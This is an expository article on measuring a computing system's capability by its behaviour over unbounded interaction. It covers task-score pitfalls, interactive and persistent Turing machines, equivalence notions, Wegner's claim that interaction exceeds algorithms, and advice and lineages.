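# Defining and measuring a system's capability by its behaviour over unbounded interaction

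## Task scores, reactions and behaviour

The capability of a computing system is what it can do. In artificial intelligence, evaluators usually express capability as a *task score*, a number that summarises how well a system did on chosen tasks under a chosen standard of success, such as the share of exam questions it answered correctly. A different approach starts from how a system responds to any input, over an interaction with no set end. This approach comes from the theory of interactive computation. *Modelling interactive computing systems* (Martin, Magnaudet and Conversy, 2022) recounts that the computer scientist Robin Milner introduced the concept of interaction to the field in the 1970s and 1980s because he thought that describing a computer as a device that works out one final answer no longer matched what computers did. Later researchers added measures based on information theory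 and on the length of computer programs.

### A machine with two states

A very small device can show the difference. It receives one symbol at a time, either 0 or 1. After each symbol, it outputs 1 if it has received an odd number of 1s so far, and 0 if the number is even. Its memory is a single bit that records "odd" or "even". A 1 flips the bit, a 0 leaves it unchanged, and the device outputs the bit's new value. If this parity machine receives 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, it outputs 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.

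The parity machine is a *system*, something that receives inputs and gives outputs. Its *environment* is everything that supplies those inputs and receives those outputs, such as a person at a keyboard or another machine. A *reaction* is the output the system gives at one moment. In the example, the first 1 produced the reaction 1 and the second 1 produced the reaction 0, so a reaction may depend on all the inputs so far, not just the current one. The *history* is the finite record of inputs and outputs up to a given moment.

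The boundary between a system and its environment depends on how they are described. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses two finite sets of signals, actions and observations. It defines an agent as a function that takes any history ending in an observation and returns a probability for each possible action. An environment is the same kind of function with the two sets swapped. Since these definitions don't determine which side is the system, a description of a capability has to state the boundary. Suppose the parity machine stored its bit on a slip of paper. The system has a memory only if the boundary includes the paper. Otherwise, it just reads and writes marks in its environment.

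A *policy* is the rule that gives a system's next action for each history. A *stream* is an endless sequence, and a system's *behaviour* is the full map from input streams to output streams. For example, the parity machine's behaviour maps the inputs x₁, x₂, x₃, … to the output stream whose nth symbol is x₁ + … + xₙ modulo 2. The one restriction on such maps is causality, which means that an output cannot depend on inputs that have not yet arrived. *Bisimilarity of Open Terms in Stream GSOS* (2018) defines a map as causal if any two input streams that agree on their first n symbols yield output streams that agree on their first n symbols.

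For a machine that involves no chance, policy and behaviour contain the same information. The policy gives an output for every non-empty finite string of inputs, and the behaviour is a causal map between endless streams. *Well-Pointed Coalgebras* (2013) treats the two as different codings of one object. If the machine does involve chance, the policy gives probabilities, and the behaviour assigns probabilities to output streams. In both cases the behaviour leaves out how the machine is built, so a device with a thousand redundant states could realise exactly the same map as the parity machine.

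### Three choices behind a score

To score a behaviour, an evaluator must choose which inputs to send, when to stop, and what counts as success. Say she sends all eight strings of three symbols, resets the machine before each string, stops after the third symbol, and counts a success whenever the last output gives the correct parity. The parity machine scores 8 out of 8. She could run the same test on a zero machine, which always outputs 0; an echo machine, which repeats the symbol it has just received; and a three-step machine, which gives the correct parity for the first three symbols and always outputs 0 after that.

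| Machine | Last output correct, all strings of 3 | Last output correct, all strings of 4 | Every output correct, all strings of 3 | Last output correct, only 000 and 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 8 of 8 | 16 of 16 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 |
| Three-step | 8 of 8 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 |
| Echo | 4 of 8 | 8 of 16 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 2 |
| Zero | 4 of 8 | 8 of 16 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 2 |

On the original test, the zero machine and the echo machine both score 4 out of 8, but on a stream of 1s the zero machine outputs only 0s and the echo machine only 1s. The parity machine and the three-step machine both score 8 out of 8, but their outputs diverge at the fourth symbol. Adding one symbol before the stop halves the three-step machine's success rate. Under a stricter standard of success, the echo and zero machines score differently, and on a narrower set of inputs the echo machine scores the same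 as the parity machine. A fifth machine, which outputs the parity with 0 and 1 exchanged, would score 0 in every column, although it tracks the same bit as the parity machine and relabelling its outputs would correct it.

Models with equal scores commonly behave differently, even outside toy examples, and machine-learning researchers call this multiplicity. Under the definition in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026), two models exhibit multiplicity if they come within a set tolerance of each other on every chosen performance metric but differ by more than a set threshold on some further measure. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) gives a medical example in which models that perform equally well may rate the same patient as low, medium or high risk. Depending on the rating, doctors would monitor the patient, admit them or move them to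 intensive care.

Evaluations of large AI systems involve the same three choices, split into many smaller ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) list the parts of an evaluation in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. The test set and prompting technique determine the inputs. The number of turns and the budget of tokens (the units of text a language model processes) largely determine when the exchange stops, and the criteria and metric determine what counts as success. Carro and colleagues also ask evaluators to record the system's version, settings and any auxiliary tools, which amounts to stating the system's boundary. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold (the software around the model) and the amount of computation allowed per answer.

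This doesn't make a task score arbitrary when the system's purpose is clear. For a user who will only ever send three symbols, the three-step machine is as good as the parity machine. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, give the example of an algorithm that detects a rare disease. Its job is to find the disease when it is present and to avoid false alarms, so the evaluator knows which metrics to use and why plain accuracy would mislead. Choosing metrics is difficult for general-purpose systems because nobody can name a single job for them.

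### Computations that halt and computations that stay on

The test above resets each machine before every string, as in the classical picture of computation. *The Emergent Computational Potential of Evolving Artificial Living Systems* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2002) describes a classical machine as receiving a finite input that is complete before the run begins, processing it and stopping. The machine starts on the next input from the same initial configuration, so nothing carries over between runs. In the paper's interactive scenario, the machine is always on and keeps its state throughout. Inputs arrive one after another and may be responses to the machine's earlier outputs.

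Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, use the term reactive systems for programs meant to maintain an ongoing interaction rather than produce a final result. Their examples are operating systems and the programs that control industrial plants. They also treat halting programs as a special case of ongoing ones, by adding an endless sequence of dummy events to any run that ends.

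Resets can erase what an evaluator wants to measure. If she resets the parity machine after every symbol, it outputs the parity of that one symbol, which is the symbol itself, so she cannot distinguish it from the echo machine however many symbols she sends. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, criticise a related practice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. Most test environments there consist of episodes that start afresh, and researchers often cut naturally continuing environments into episodes as well. Bowling and Elelimy would rather judge how an agent behaves in response to its experience, with "all past experience" as its training and all future experience as its test. They concede that two agents in the same environment will usually have different histories, and that their proposed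 measure does not rank one agent above the other.

Feedback has the same effect on much simpler devices. Suppose an environment first sends a 1, then sends a 1 whenever the machine's latest output was 0 and a 0 whenever it was 1. The parity machine receives a 1 followed by endless 0s, because its output becomes 1 and stays there. The zero machine receives endless 1s, and the echo machine receives 1, 0, 1, 0 without end. No list of inputs prepared in advance can replace this environment, since what it sends depends on the machine. The full behaviour does cover this case, because it includes a reaction to every possible input stream, including whichever one the feedback generates.

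*Unbounded* interaction has no fixed last step. Another symbol can always follow, though the history at any moment is finite. The term implies nothing about memory or speed. The parity machine can go on forever with one bit, and it never has to get through infinitely many steps in a finite time, because it takes a symbol, gives an output and waits. Real devices break down, and Wiedermann and van Leeuwen remark that in practice an organism's lifespan limits its computation, but the definition doesn't specify a lifespan.

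### Finite-state machines, Turing machines and algorithmic complexity

A *finite-state machine* has a fixed, finite set of internal states, and its current state and the incoming symbol determine its next state. If it also outputs a symbol at each step, it is a *finite-state transducer*. The parity machine is a finite-state transducer with two states. The three-step machine needs six, although it is right for a much shorter time. Some simple tasks are impossible for any finite-state transducer when the interaction is unbounded. Suppose a transducer with k states had to report after each symbol whether it had received more 1s than 0s. If it receives only 1s, there are more counts from 1 to k + 1 than there are states, so two of those counts, i and a larger j, must leave it in the same state. If i 0s then follow in each case, the transducer gives the same final output both times, but the correct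 answers differ because the first history contains equal numbers of 1s and 0s and the second contains more 1s.

A *Turing machine* can do this job because it can keep a tally of any length. It too has finitely many states, but it works on an endless tape divided into squares. At each step, the current state and the symbol on the current square determine what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives one example with two states that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever on a blank tape, and another that adds two numbers and halts. The adding machine represents a number n as a row of n + 1 strokes, so 3 + 4 appears as four strokes, a gap and five strokes. The machine fills the gap and erases two strokes, which leaves eight, the notation for 7. This machine has an infinite tape but soon halts, while the parity machine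 runs for ever with almost no memory, so endless memory and endless operation are separate assumptions. Alan Turing devised his original definition for computing the digits of real numbers, and it did not include halting. Emil Post, who wanted to formalise problem solving, required a halting state. *Interactive* Turing machines combine endless memory with endless operation, since they keep their tape while they exchange an endless stream of symbols with an environment.

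*Algorithmic complexity* measures a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a row of ten thousand 1s, which is simple because a short loop prints it. The only large part of the program is the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. The first n digits of π are simple for a similar reason. Most strings are not simple, since fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. The record of n fair coin tosses therefore almost certainly has a complexity close to n. Changing the programming language shifts the figure by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. A serious drawback of the measure is that no program can compute it for every string. Compression software such as gzip gives an upper estimate, but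 in general there is no way to tell how far it is above the true value.

A system's outputs can be complex because its environment is, so their complexity doesn't directly measure the system's capability. Given a stream of 1s, the parity machine outputs 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is about as simple as a string can be. Given coin tosses, the same machine produces output as complex as the tosses, up to a constant, because a short program can recover the input from the output.

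### From behaviour to capability

Educational testers have long distinguished a score from the ability behind it, and some AI researchers have adopted their methods. According to Jo and Wilson, nearly all current AI evaluations rely on classical test theory, which treats a score as a true value plus random error and so averages over the questions as if each were equally informative. Item response theory gives each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. In its simplest versions, the probability of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the candidate's ability and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two models with the same number of correct answers can then receive different ability estimates if they miss questions of different discrimination. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed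 and colleagues, 2026) describes capability in this tradition as a hidden property that explains and predicts a system's success across tasks, with more of it always helping.

These methods get more out of a set of results than an average does, and they can predict results on new questions. But they start from success and failure, so someone must already have made the three choices. Starting from behaviour postpones those choices but leaves far too much to report. A copy of the parity machine that goes wrong only at the millionth symbol behaves differently from the original, but it is not obviously less capable in any sense that matters. The machine with exchanged outputs disagrees with the parity machine at every step, yet it holds the same information. And if the zero machine had a switch that made it report parity, its present behaviour would be a poor guide to what it could do. A definition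 of capability therefore has to specify which facts about behaviour count.

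## Capability as the set of possible reactions

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen consider every fact about a machine's outputs but ignore how it works inside. They argue that an investigator can study the computing power of an organism or a device without knowing the algorithms it runs. She needs to know only the system's elementary actions and how it can interact with its environment, such as what data can arrive, whether that data can depend on earlier outputs, and whether the system can store data in the environment.

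A machine with finitely many states can give only finitely many reactions at any one moment, but over endless input it can order those reactions in infinitely many ways. The parity machine has two possible reactions, 0 and 1. After ten symbols it may have produced any of 1,024 output strings, and after twenty, any of 1,048,576.

Let K be a kind of machine, for instance all machines with two states. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen define the computing power of K as the set B(K) of behaviours that at least one machine of kind K realises. They call these behaviours transductions. Computing power in this sense belongs to the kind rather than to any single machine.

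The result depends heavily on the choice of K. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen point out that a stronger model than necessary is acceptable for simulating an organism, because it makes the simulation easier, but not for measuring the organism's computing potential, which it would overestimate. For example, the parity machine is also a Turing machine that never uses its tape. If we classified it that way, it would have the same B(K) as machines that can compare the numbers of 1s and 0s in any history, which no machine with a fixed, finite set of states can do. For living organisms, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen choose machines with finitely many states. They postulate, based on a common belief, that an organism has an astronomical but finite number of distinguishable internal configurations.

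### Transducers and Turing machines with ports

Their basic model of an organism is the *interactive finite transducer*, a finite-state transducer that works on endless streams. Instead of reading an input tape, the machine receives symbols one at a time through an input port and sends symbols out through an output port. It can use an earlier symbol only if its state has stored it.

Each port carries 0, 1 or λ, where λ means that neither 0 nor 1 is currently there. The transducer therefore maps endless streams of these symbols to endless streams of the same symbols. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen report that several different devices, including discrete neural nets adapted to endless input, realise the same maps. The power of interactive finite transducers thus doesn't depend on a particular construction.

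An *interactive Turing machine* has the same ports, but its interior is that of a Turing machine. *On the Executability of Interactive Computation* (Luttik and Yang, 2016) extends the ordinary Turing machine's step rule so that each step depends partly on an incoming symbol and also yields an outgoing symbol. Either symbol may be λ.

A Turing machine could work on its tape forever and never answer. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen exclude this with a *finite-delay condition*, under which a machine that receives a 0 or a 1 must output a 0 or a 1 within a finite time. An input stream with infinitely many 0s and 1s then always produces an output stream with infinitely many 0s and 1s. The condition sets no fixed limit on the delay, so the machine may take longer and longer to answer as its tape fills up.

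Timing counts as part of behaviour only if the λs are kept. Suppose a late echo machine outputs each symbol one step after receiving it. On the input 1, 0, 1 it outputs λ, 1, 0, whereas the ordinary echo machine outputs 1, 0, 1. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen keep the λs, so under their definition the two machines realise different transductions. Luttik and Yang delete the λs, and both machines then map every stream of 0s and 1s to itself. An evaluator who cares about response time needs a definition that keeps the λs.

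Deleting the λs also loosens causality. For example, a machine may wait for two inputs, output their sum modulo 2, and then wait for two more, so its first 0 or 1 requires two inputs and its second requires four. The machine still can't retract an output, and Luttik and Yang state a theorem by van Leeuwen and Wiedermann that makes this restriction precise. An interactive Turing machine with finite delay can compute a map φ, defined on all streams of 0s and 1s, if and only if some ordinary computable function f on finite strings approximates φ. This means that lengthening the input to f may extend its output but never changes the symbols already there, and that as the finite inputs grow towards a stream x, the outputs of f grow towards φ(x).

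Some easily described maps fail this test. One sends the stream of all 0s to itself and every stream that contains a 1 to the stream of all 1s. If the input begins with 0s, the machine has to give its first output after reading k of them, for some finite k. If it outputs 0, the next symbol may be a 1, which makes that output wrong, and the machine can't change it. If it outputs 1, it is wrong on the stream of all 0s. More memory wouldn't help, because the correct first output depends on input that hasn't arrived yet.

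### Persistent Turing machines

Goldin, Smolka and Wegner (2001), in *Turing Machines, Transition Systems, and Interaction*, build an endless interaction out of ordinary runs that halt. Their *persistent Turing machine* has a read-only input tape, a work tape and a write-only output tape. The environment puts a whole word on the input tape, and the machine computes, leaves a word on the output tape and halts before the next word arrives. Goldin, Smolka and Wegner call each run a macrostep. The output tape is blank at the start of each macrostep, but the work tape keeps its contents from the previous one and so serves as the machine's memory.

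An *interaction stream* is an endless sequence of pairs, each containing an input word and an output word. A machine's *persistent stream language* is the set of all interaction streams it can produce when it starts with an empty work tape. The machines may be nondeterministic, meaning more than one next step may be possible, so the same inputs can occur with different outputs in different streams. If the machine never halts on an input, a special symbol replaces the output for that input and every later one.

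One example is the latch, which outputs the first bit of the previous input word. It outputs 1 at the first step, when there is no previous word. Given the one-bit words 1, 0, 0, 1, it outputs 1, 1, 0, 0.

Erasing the work tape before every macrostep makes the machine what Goldin, Smolka and Wegner call amnesic, and the latch then outputs 1 every time. They prove that no other amnesic machine can replace the original latch. In the example, the third pair is input 0 with output 0. An amnesic machine that can produce this pair at the third step can also produce it at the first, because it starts every step in the same condition. The original latch never produces this pair at the first step, because its first output is always 1. Some machines behave the same when made amnesic, such as one that squares each number it receives.

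Reactions are larger in this model than in the models with ports. Erkens's *The Turing machine model extended with interaction* describes an answering machine with three commands. "Record" adds a message to the work tape and returns "ok", "play" outputs everything on the tape, and "erase" clears the tape and returns "done". The reply to "play" can be any length, so if a whole word counts as one reaction, the machine has infinitely many possible reactions, contrary to Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's premise. The premise holds if the machine instead sends each word symbol by symbol with an end marker. *Reactive Turing Machines* (Baeten, Luttik and van Tilburg, 2011) uses this method to translate persistent Turing machines into its own model.

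In the journal version of their paper, Goldin, Smolka and colleagues (2004) hypothesise that persistent Turing machines capture the intuitive notion of sequential interactive computation, much as ordinary Turing machines are thought to capture the notion of an algorithm. The hypothesis can't be a theorem because it compares a formal model with an intuition. *Topological Interpretation of Interactive Computation* (2019) returns to the hypothesis and adds a mathematical model of the environment.

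### When two machines count as the same

A set of behaviours is well defined only if it is clear when two machines behave in the same way. The strictest standard that Goldin, Smolka and Wegner consider is isomorphism, a one-to-one match between the machines' states and between their transitions. It is too strict here because it distinguishes machines that differ only in redundant memory. Erkens describes a persistent Turing machine that reports parity but also copies every input word to its work tape, so its memory keeps growing. A version that stored only one bit would react identically at every moment, but the two machines would not be isomorphic.

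Two machines are *stream equivalent* if they have the same set of interaction streams. This standard ignores redundant memory. *Bisimulation* ignores it too, but compares the machines step by step. Two machines are bisimilar if the states of one can be linked to the states of the other, beginning with the two starting states, so that linked states always allow matching moves. Whenever one machine can make a move from a linked state, the other must be able to make a move with the same input and output from its linked state, and the two new states must also be linked. Erkens's parity machine and the one-bit version are bisimilar, because each possible work tape can be linked to the bit that gives its parity.

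Stream equivalence and bisimulation agree for deterministic machines that react to every input. Each state of such a machine produces exactly one output for each input. If two of these machines have the same streams, pairing the states they reach after the same inputs gives a bisimulation.

Nondeterministic machines can be stream equivalent without being bisimilar. Take two machines, an early chooser and a late chooser, that ignore their inputs and repeat a two-step cycle, outputting 0 at the first step and either 0 or 1 at the second. The early chooser picks its second output during the first step and stores it, while the late chooser picks it during the second step. For any input stream, both machines can produce exactly the output streams with 0 in every odd position, so they are stream equivalent. But after one step, the early chooser may be in a state where its next output must be 0,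 while the late chooser's only possible state still allows either 0 or 1. No bisimulation can link these two states, so the machines are not bisimilar.

An environment that only sends symbols to one of these machines and reads the replies can never determine when the choice took place. An evaluator who can copy the machine after the first step can, because two copies of the early chooser always give the same second output, while two copies of the late chooser may give different ones.

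Goldin, Smolka and Wegner use a pair of machines that refuse some inputs, so even an ordinary environment can detect the difference between them. Both machines first accept only a 0 and output 1. The first machine then accepts either a 0, with output 1, or a 1, with output 0, and returns to its start. The second has by then already fixed on one of those two moves and refuses the other input. If an environment sends 0 and then 1, the second machine may therefore get stuck. The two machines still have the same set of streams, because a run that gets stuck produces no endless stream.

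Baeten and colleagues argue that comparing sets of strings is too coarse for reactive systems because it leaves out all moments of choice. They represent a behaviour as a transition system, a network of states and labelled moves, and compare transition systems by a form of bisimulation that also allows for hidden internal steps. A definition of capability based on inputs and outputs alone does not need this much detail if the machine accepts every input and nobody can copy it. Machines that refuse inputs do require a finer comparison than stream equivalence, but researchers have proposed many standards between stream equivalence and bisimulation.

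### Outputs, behaviours and classes of behaviours

"The set of possible reactions" is ambiguous. It could mean a system's *output set*, which contains every string the system can output on at least one input. It could mean the system's behaviour, which for a fixed deterministic system is a single map from input streams to output streams. Or it could mean B(K), the class of behaviours that machines of kind K can realise.

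The output set is a poor guide to capability. The echo machine can output any string of 0s and 1s, since the environment can send any string. The parity machine can too, if the environment sends a 1 whenever the output has to change and a 0 otherwise. A machine that ignores its inputs and tosses a coin at every step has the same output set. After any input, it can give either the correct parity or the wrong one. The coin machine would rank above the other two if capability were measured by the number of possible reactions to each input, although it is useful only for producing random bits.

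Computer scientists usually use "power" to mean a class of behaviours. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen apply "computing power" to kinds of machine and compare the transductions that each kind can realise. An earlier paper, *A Computational Model of Interaction in Embedded Systems* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2001), uses the word "capabilities" and shows that the recognition and generation capabilities of interactive components are identical. This result applies to components in general, since a particular component may only recognise or only generate.

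Goldin and Wegner (1999), in *Behavior and Expressiveness of Persistent Turing Machines*, characterise a machine's behaviour by its input-output streams and define expressiveness relative to that behaviour. The proof about the latch makes this kind of comparison by showing that some persistent machines have stream languages that no amnesic machine has. Luttik and Yang call a machine's set of paired input and output streams its "interactive behaviour" and use "behavioural expressiveness" for what a whole model can do.

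Under these definitions, a fixed deterministic machine has only one behaviour. If K contains only that machine, B(K) has one member, whether the machine is a thermostat or a chess program. B(K) can have more than one member only if something is allowed to vary, such as the transition table, the program or the initial contents of the memory. The definitions leave open which changes to the set-up an evaluator should allow.

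### Counting behaviours over three steps

With binary inputs and outputs, a causal behaviour over three steps fixes a reaction to each of the 2 input strings of length one, the 4 of length two and the 8 of length three. That makes 14 choices between 0 and 1, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 causal behaviours. Over n steps there are 2^(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2).

A memoryless machine must use the same rule at every step. Only four rules turn one binary symbol into another: always output 0, always output 1, repeat the input, or swap 0 and 1. Memoryless machines can therefore realise only four behaviours, however long the interaction lasts.

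A machine with two states and a fixed starting state has a table with four entries, one for each combination of state and input. Each entry specifies one of two next states and one of two outputs, which gives four possibilities. There are 4⁴ = 256 such tables, but they realise only 148 different behaviours:

- In 64 tables, the machine never leaves its starting state.
- In another 48, it can reach the other state but follows the same output rule there. These tables and the 64 above give only the 4 memoryless behaviours.
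- The remaining 144 tables all give different behaviours. The machine's output rule reveals which state it is in, so the reactions over three steps are enough to reconstruct the whole table.

| Steps | Input strings that need a reaction | All causal behaviours | Memoryless machines | Two-state machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 | 4 | 40 |
| 3 | 14 | 16,384 | 4 | 148 |
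| 4 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 4 | 148 |

Two states thus cover less than 1% of what is possible over three steps. Seven states would cover everything, because the machine could keep a separate state for each input string of length zero, one or two and then give any reaction to the third symbol. For any fixed number of steps, some finite number of states is enough. The limits of a kind of machine appear only if its number of states is capped or the interaction can go on without end.

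The echo machine can output all eight strings of three symbols, the largest possible output set, but it realises only one of the 16,384 behaviours. Another 127 behaviours, including the parity machine's, have the same output set. To produce eight different outputs from eight inputs, a machine must react differently to a 0 and a 1 at every point in the interaction. There are seven such points, one before the first symbol, two before the second and four before the third. At each, the machine can either repeat the symbol or swap it for the other one, so 2⁷ = 128 behaviours have the full output set. An evaluator who recorded only the outputs could not tell these 128 apart.

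Over endless interaction, even interactive Turing machines realise only a small part of the causal behaviours. Each machine has a finite description, so all of them fit into one numbered list. One behaviour missing from the list outputs at step n, whatever the input, the opposite of machine n's nth output on a stream of 0s. It therefore differs from machine n at step n when the input is all 0s. To realise this behaviour, a machine would need advice, which is outside information that may not be computable.

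## Ranking systems by the behaviours they can realise

One can rank kinds of system by comparing their classes B(K), without choosing any tasks. Kind L is at least as capable as kind K if B(L) contains every behaviour in B(K), and more capable if B(L) also contains others. For instance, two-state machines are more capable than memoryless ones because they realise the four memoryless behaviours and 144 others.

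This ordering leaves many pairs unranked. For example, it doesn't rank two-state machines against machines of any size whose reactions depend only on the last three symbols. The parity machine has two states, but no machine limited to the last three symbols can match it, because such a machine reacts identically to 1000 and 0000, which differ in parity. A machine limited to the last three symbols can, however, output the symbol it received two steps earlier. No two-state machine can do this, because storing two symbols takes four states.

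Two fixed deterministic machines also cannot be ranked against each other unless they behave identically, because each has exactly one behaviour. The ordering is more informative for large classes of machines. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen apply it to finite transducers, interactive Turing machines and interactive Turing machines with advice, then try to establish which living and artificial systems belong at each level.

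### Using the environment as memory

Interactive finite transducers rank lowest. However many states such a machine has, it can't keep track of whether it has received more 1s than 0s. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen let the transducer move around an unlimited environment and leave marks that it can later recognise or remove. A finite set of marks is enough to give it the power of an interactive Turing machine.

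The extra power comes from storing information outside the transducer's internal states. For example, a transducer on an endless row of squares could mark its starting square, then move one square right for every 1 it receives and one square left for every 0. Its distance from the mark stores the difference between the two counts. Because it can detect when it is back at the mark, its internal states need to record only which side of the mark it is on. If it outputs 1 whenever it is to the right of the mark, it correctly reports after any history whether it has received more 1s than 0s.

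The general argument is similar. A Turing machine consists of a finite control and a tape, so the transducer can act as the control and the marked environment as the tape. Conversely, an interactive Turing machine can record the marked environment on its own tape. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen compare this with Turing's model of a person calculating on paper. In their view, only the finite control corresponds to the person's mind, and the tape to the paper. They suggest that the invention of writing raised each literate person from a finite-state machine to an interactive Turing machine.

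As with the parity machine that stored its bit on paper, the extra memory counts only if the system's boundary includes it. If the squares belong to the environment, seeing the mark is an input and moving is an output, and the transducer still realises only a finite-state behaviour. The result also assumes that nothing else disturbs the marks.

### Wegner's claim that interaction exceeds algorithms

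The computer scientist Peter Wegner argued that interaction lets a machine do things no algorithm can. Wegner (1995), in *Tutorial Notes*, presented Turing machines with added input actions as a counterexample to the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can compute everything that is intuitively computable. He set out the argument more fully in a 1997 article, *Why Interaction Is More Powerful than Algorithms*, which he drafted as *The Paradigm Shift from Algorithms to Interaction* (Wegner, 1996).

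Wegner's main formal argument begins with the input to an interaction machine, which no finite tape can replace because the environment can always send more. The possible input streams are all the infinite sequences over a finite alphabet, and no list can contain them all. Wegner concludes that a Turing machine can't express the behaviour of an interaction machine and that no formal system can describe that behaviour completely.

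The premise about input streams is true, but the parity machine can also receive more input streams than any list can contain, and two states and four transitions describe it completely. The number of possible input streams therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to compute the right reactions.

Wegner also bases an argument on what he calls an identity machine, which, like the echo machine, outputs whatever it receives. It can mimic any Turing machine if the environment supplies that machine's outputs. Similarly, a program with no knowledge of chess can play two masters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, and Wegner says it can win half its games. But the program only copies moves, so each master is in effect playing the other. The system has chess skill only if its boundary includes that second master.

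In *Why Church's thesis still holds*, Prasse and Rittgen (1998) defend the thesis and point out that Wegner's definition of computability differs markedly from the classical one. In *Beyond Turing Machines*, Ammon (2009), who sides with Wegner, quotes their conclusion that interaction machines "cannot compute non-recursive functions", which are the functions that no Turing machine can compute.

Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, offer a more concrete reply. Suppose someone teaches a computer by typing to it, and a recorder punches every keystroke onto paper tape. At the end of the computer's working life, we give the tape to an identical computer with the same initial program. The second computer goes through the same states and produces the same outputs, although all its input was fixed before it started. Cockshott and Michaelson also show how to turn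 an ordinary Turing machine into a persistent one, which is still an ordinary Turing machine but doesn't halt. Wherever the original program would halt, the new one returns to its starting state, keeps its work tape and reads the next input.

The replay shows that, given the same history, an ordinary machine can compute every reaction of the interactive one. Wegner could object that the tape doesn't exist until the interaction is over, since the environment may respond to the machine's outputs. This is a real difference between interactive and classical computation, but it concerns only how the inputs arise.

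Cockshott and Michaelson grant that Wegner's distinction has some practical validity. They describe a computer with a start-up chip of 2¹⁹ bits, a blank disk and no input. They estimate that the information on its disk and in its output, measured by the length of the shortest program that would produce it, can never exceed 2¹⁹ + 1 bits. A computer that accepts input has no such limit, because it can take in information from outside.

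*Feedback on Wegner Paper*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Edinburgh, objects that Wegner neither formally defines an interaction machine nor proves that it can do strictly more than a Turing machine. The notes also question his distinction between concurrency, which he accepts algorithms can express, and interaction, which he says they can't. Two programs that exchange messages are concurrent if a model includes both. If the model treats one of them as the environment, the other becomes an interaction machine, though neither program has changed. The notes do find Wegner's topic interesting, since it concerns systems that we can model only partially because they depend on their surroundings. In *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, Aaronson treats Wegner and Dina Goldin's later version of the claim that interaction exceeds Turing machines as a simple misunderstanding.

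Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2001), in *Beyond the Turing Limit*, also reject the claim that interaction alone is enough. In their account, interactive Turing machines extend classical computation from finite strings to infinite ones, but each step is still computable from the machine's current state and input, even if the machine runs forever.

*Superrecursive Features of Interactive Computation* (Burgin, 2007) identifies ways an interactive system could compute more than a Turing machine. A component might itself be more powerful than a Turing machine, start with uncomputable information, or interact with a partner more powerful than a Turing machine. The timing of the exchanges, or the places where the components write their data, might also be uncomputable. For example, suppose one device writes only 0s on a shared tape and another writes only 1s. If they take turns, the tape alternates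 between 1 and 0, but if their relative speeds vary in an uncomputable way, it can contain an uncomputable sequence, even though both devices are trivial. Burgin also states a theorem that computable components coordinated by a computable device can compute only what Turing machines can, which rules out any other source of extra power.

### Advice, lineages and communities

*Advice* is a precise way to give a machine uncomputable information. An advice function f assigns a finite string to each positive whole number. At time t, the machine may request any value from f(1) to f(t), and the string appears on a special tape in a single step. The function need not be computable, but it can't depend on which symbols the machine has received.

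With one bit of advice per step, a machine can produce a behaviour that no interactive Turing machine can produce without advice. The behaviour missing from the numbered list of interactive Turing machines has a fixed output at each step n, whatever the input, and the advice f(n) can supply that output.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen give an example in which the input matters. The environment sends the descriptions of all Turing machines, ordered by length. After each one, the receiving machine has to output 1 if the described machine accepts its own description and 0 if it doesn't. If the input departs from the list, the receiving machine copies what follows. A version of Turing's argument about the halting problem (determining whether a given program will ever stop) shows that no machine without advice can do this.

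The advice for length n is the description of the longest-running machine among those that have descriptions of that length and halt when given their own description. The receiving machine simulates this machine and the machine in question side by side, each on its own description. If the machine in question is still running when the longest-running machine stops, it will never stop, so the answer is 0. One string of n symbols is therefore enough to answer the question for every machine with a description of that length.

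A *lineage* reaches the same level without an advice tape. It is an infinite sequence of finite transducers, only one of which is active at a time. Some of each transducer's states are global, meaning that all later transducers have them too. When an input symbol takes the active transducer into a global state, the next transducer takes over in that state and receives the next symbol.

Such a lineage can compare the numbers of 1s and 0s. Member i has enough states to store any difference from −i to i. When the difference reaches either limit, member i enters a global state that records the difference, and member i + 1, which can store a wider range, continues. Only finitely many members have been active at any moment, but the lineage never runs out of states.

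Wiedermann and van Leeuwen sketch why lineages can realise the same behaviours as interactive Turing machines with advice. To simulate a lineage, a machine obtains the description of the next transducer as advice at each handover. To simulate a machine with a lineage, they divide the input into blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more symbols. Member i has to continue the simulation only to the end of block i, which is symbol i(i + 1)/2 of the input (symbol 55 for member 10). By then the machine can have reached only finitely many configurations and requested only finitely many advice strings, so a large enough finite transducer can encode them all in its states.

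If a program could print each member's description in turn, an interactive Turing machine could run that program and simulate the lineage without advice. The extra power therefore comes entirely from sequences of transducers that no program can generate.

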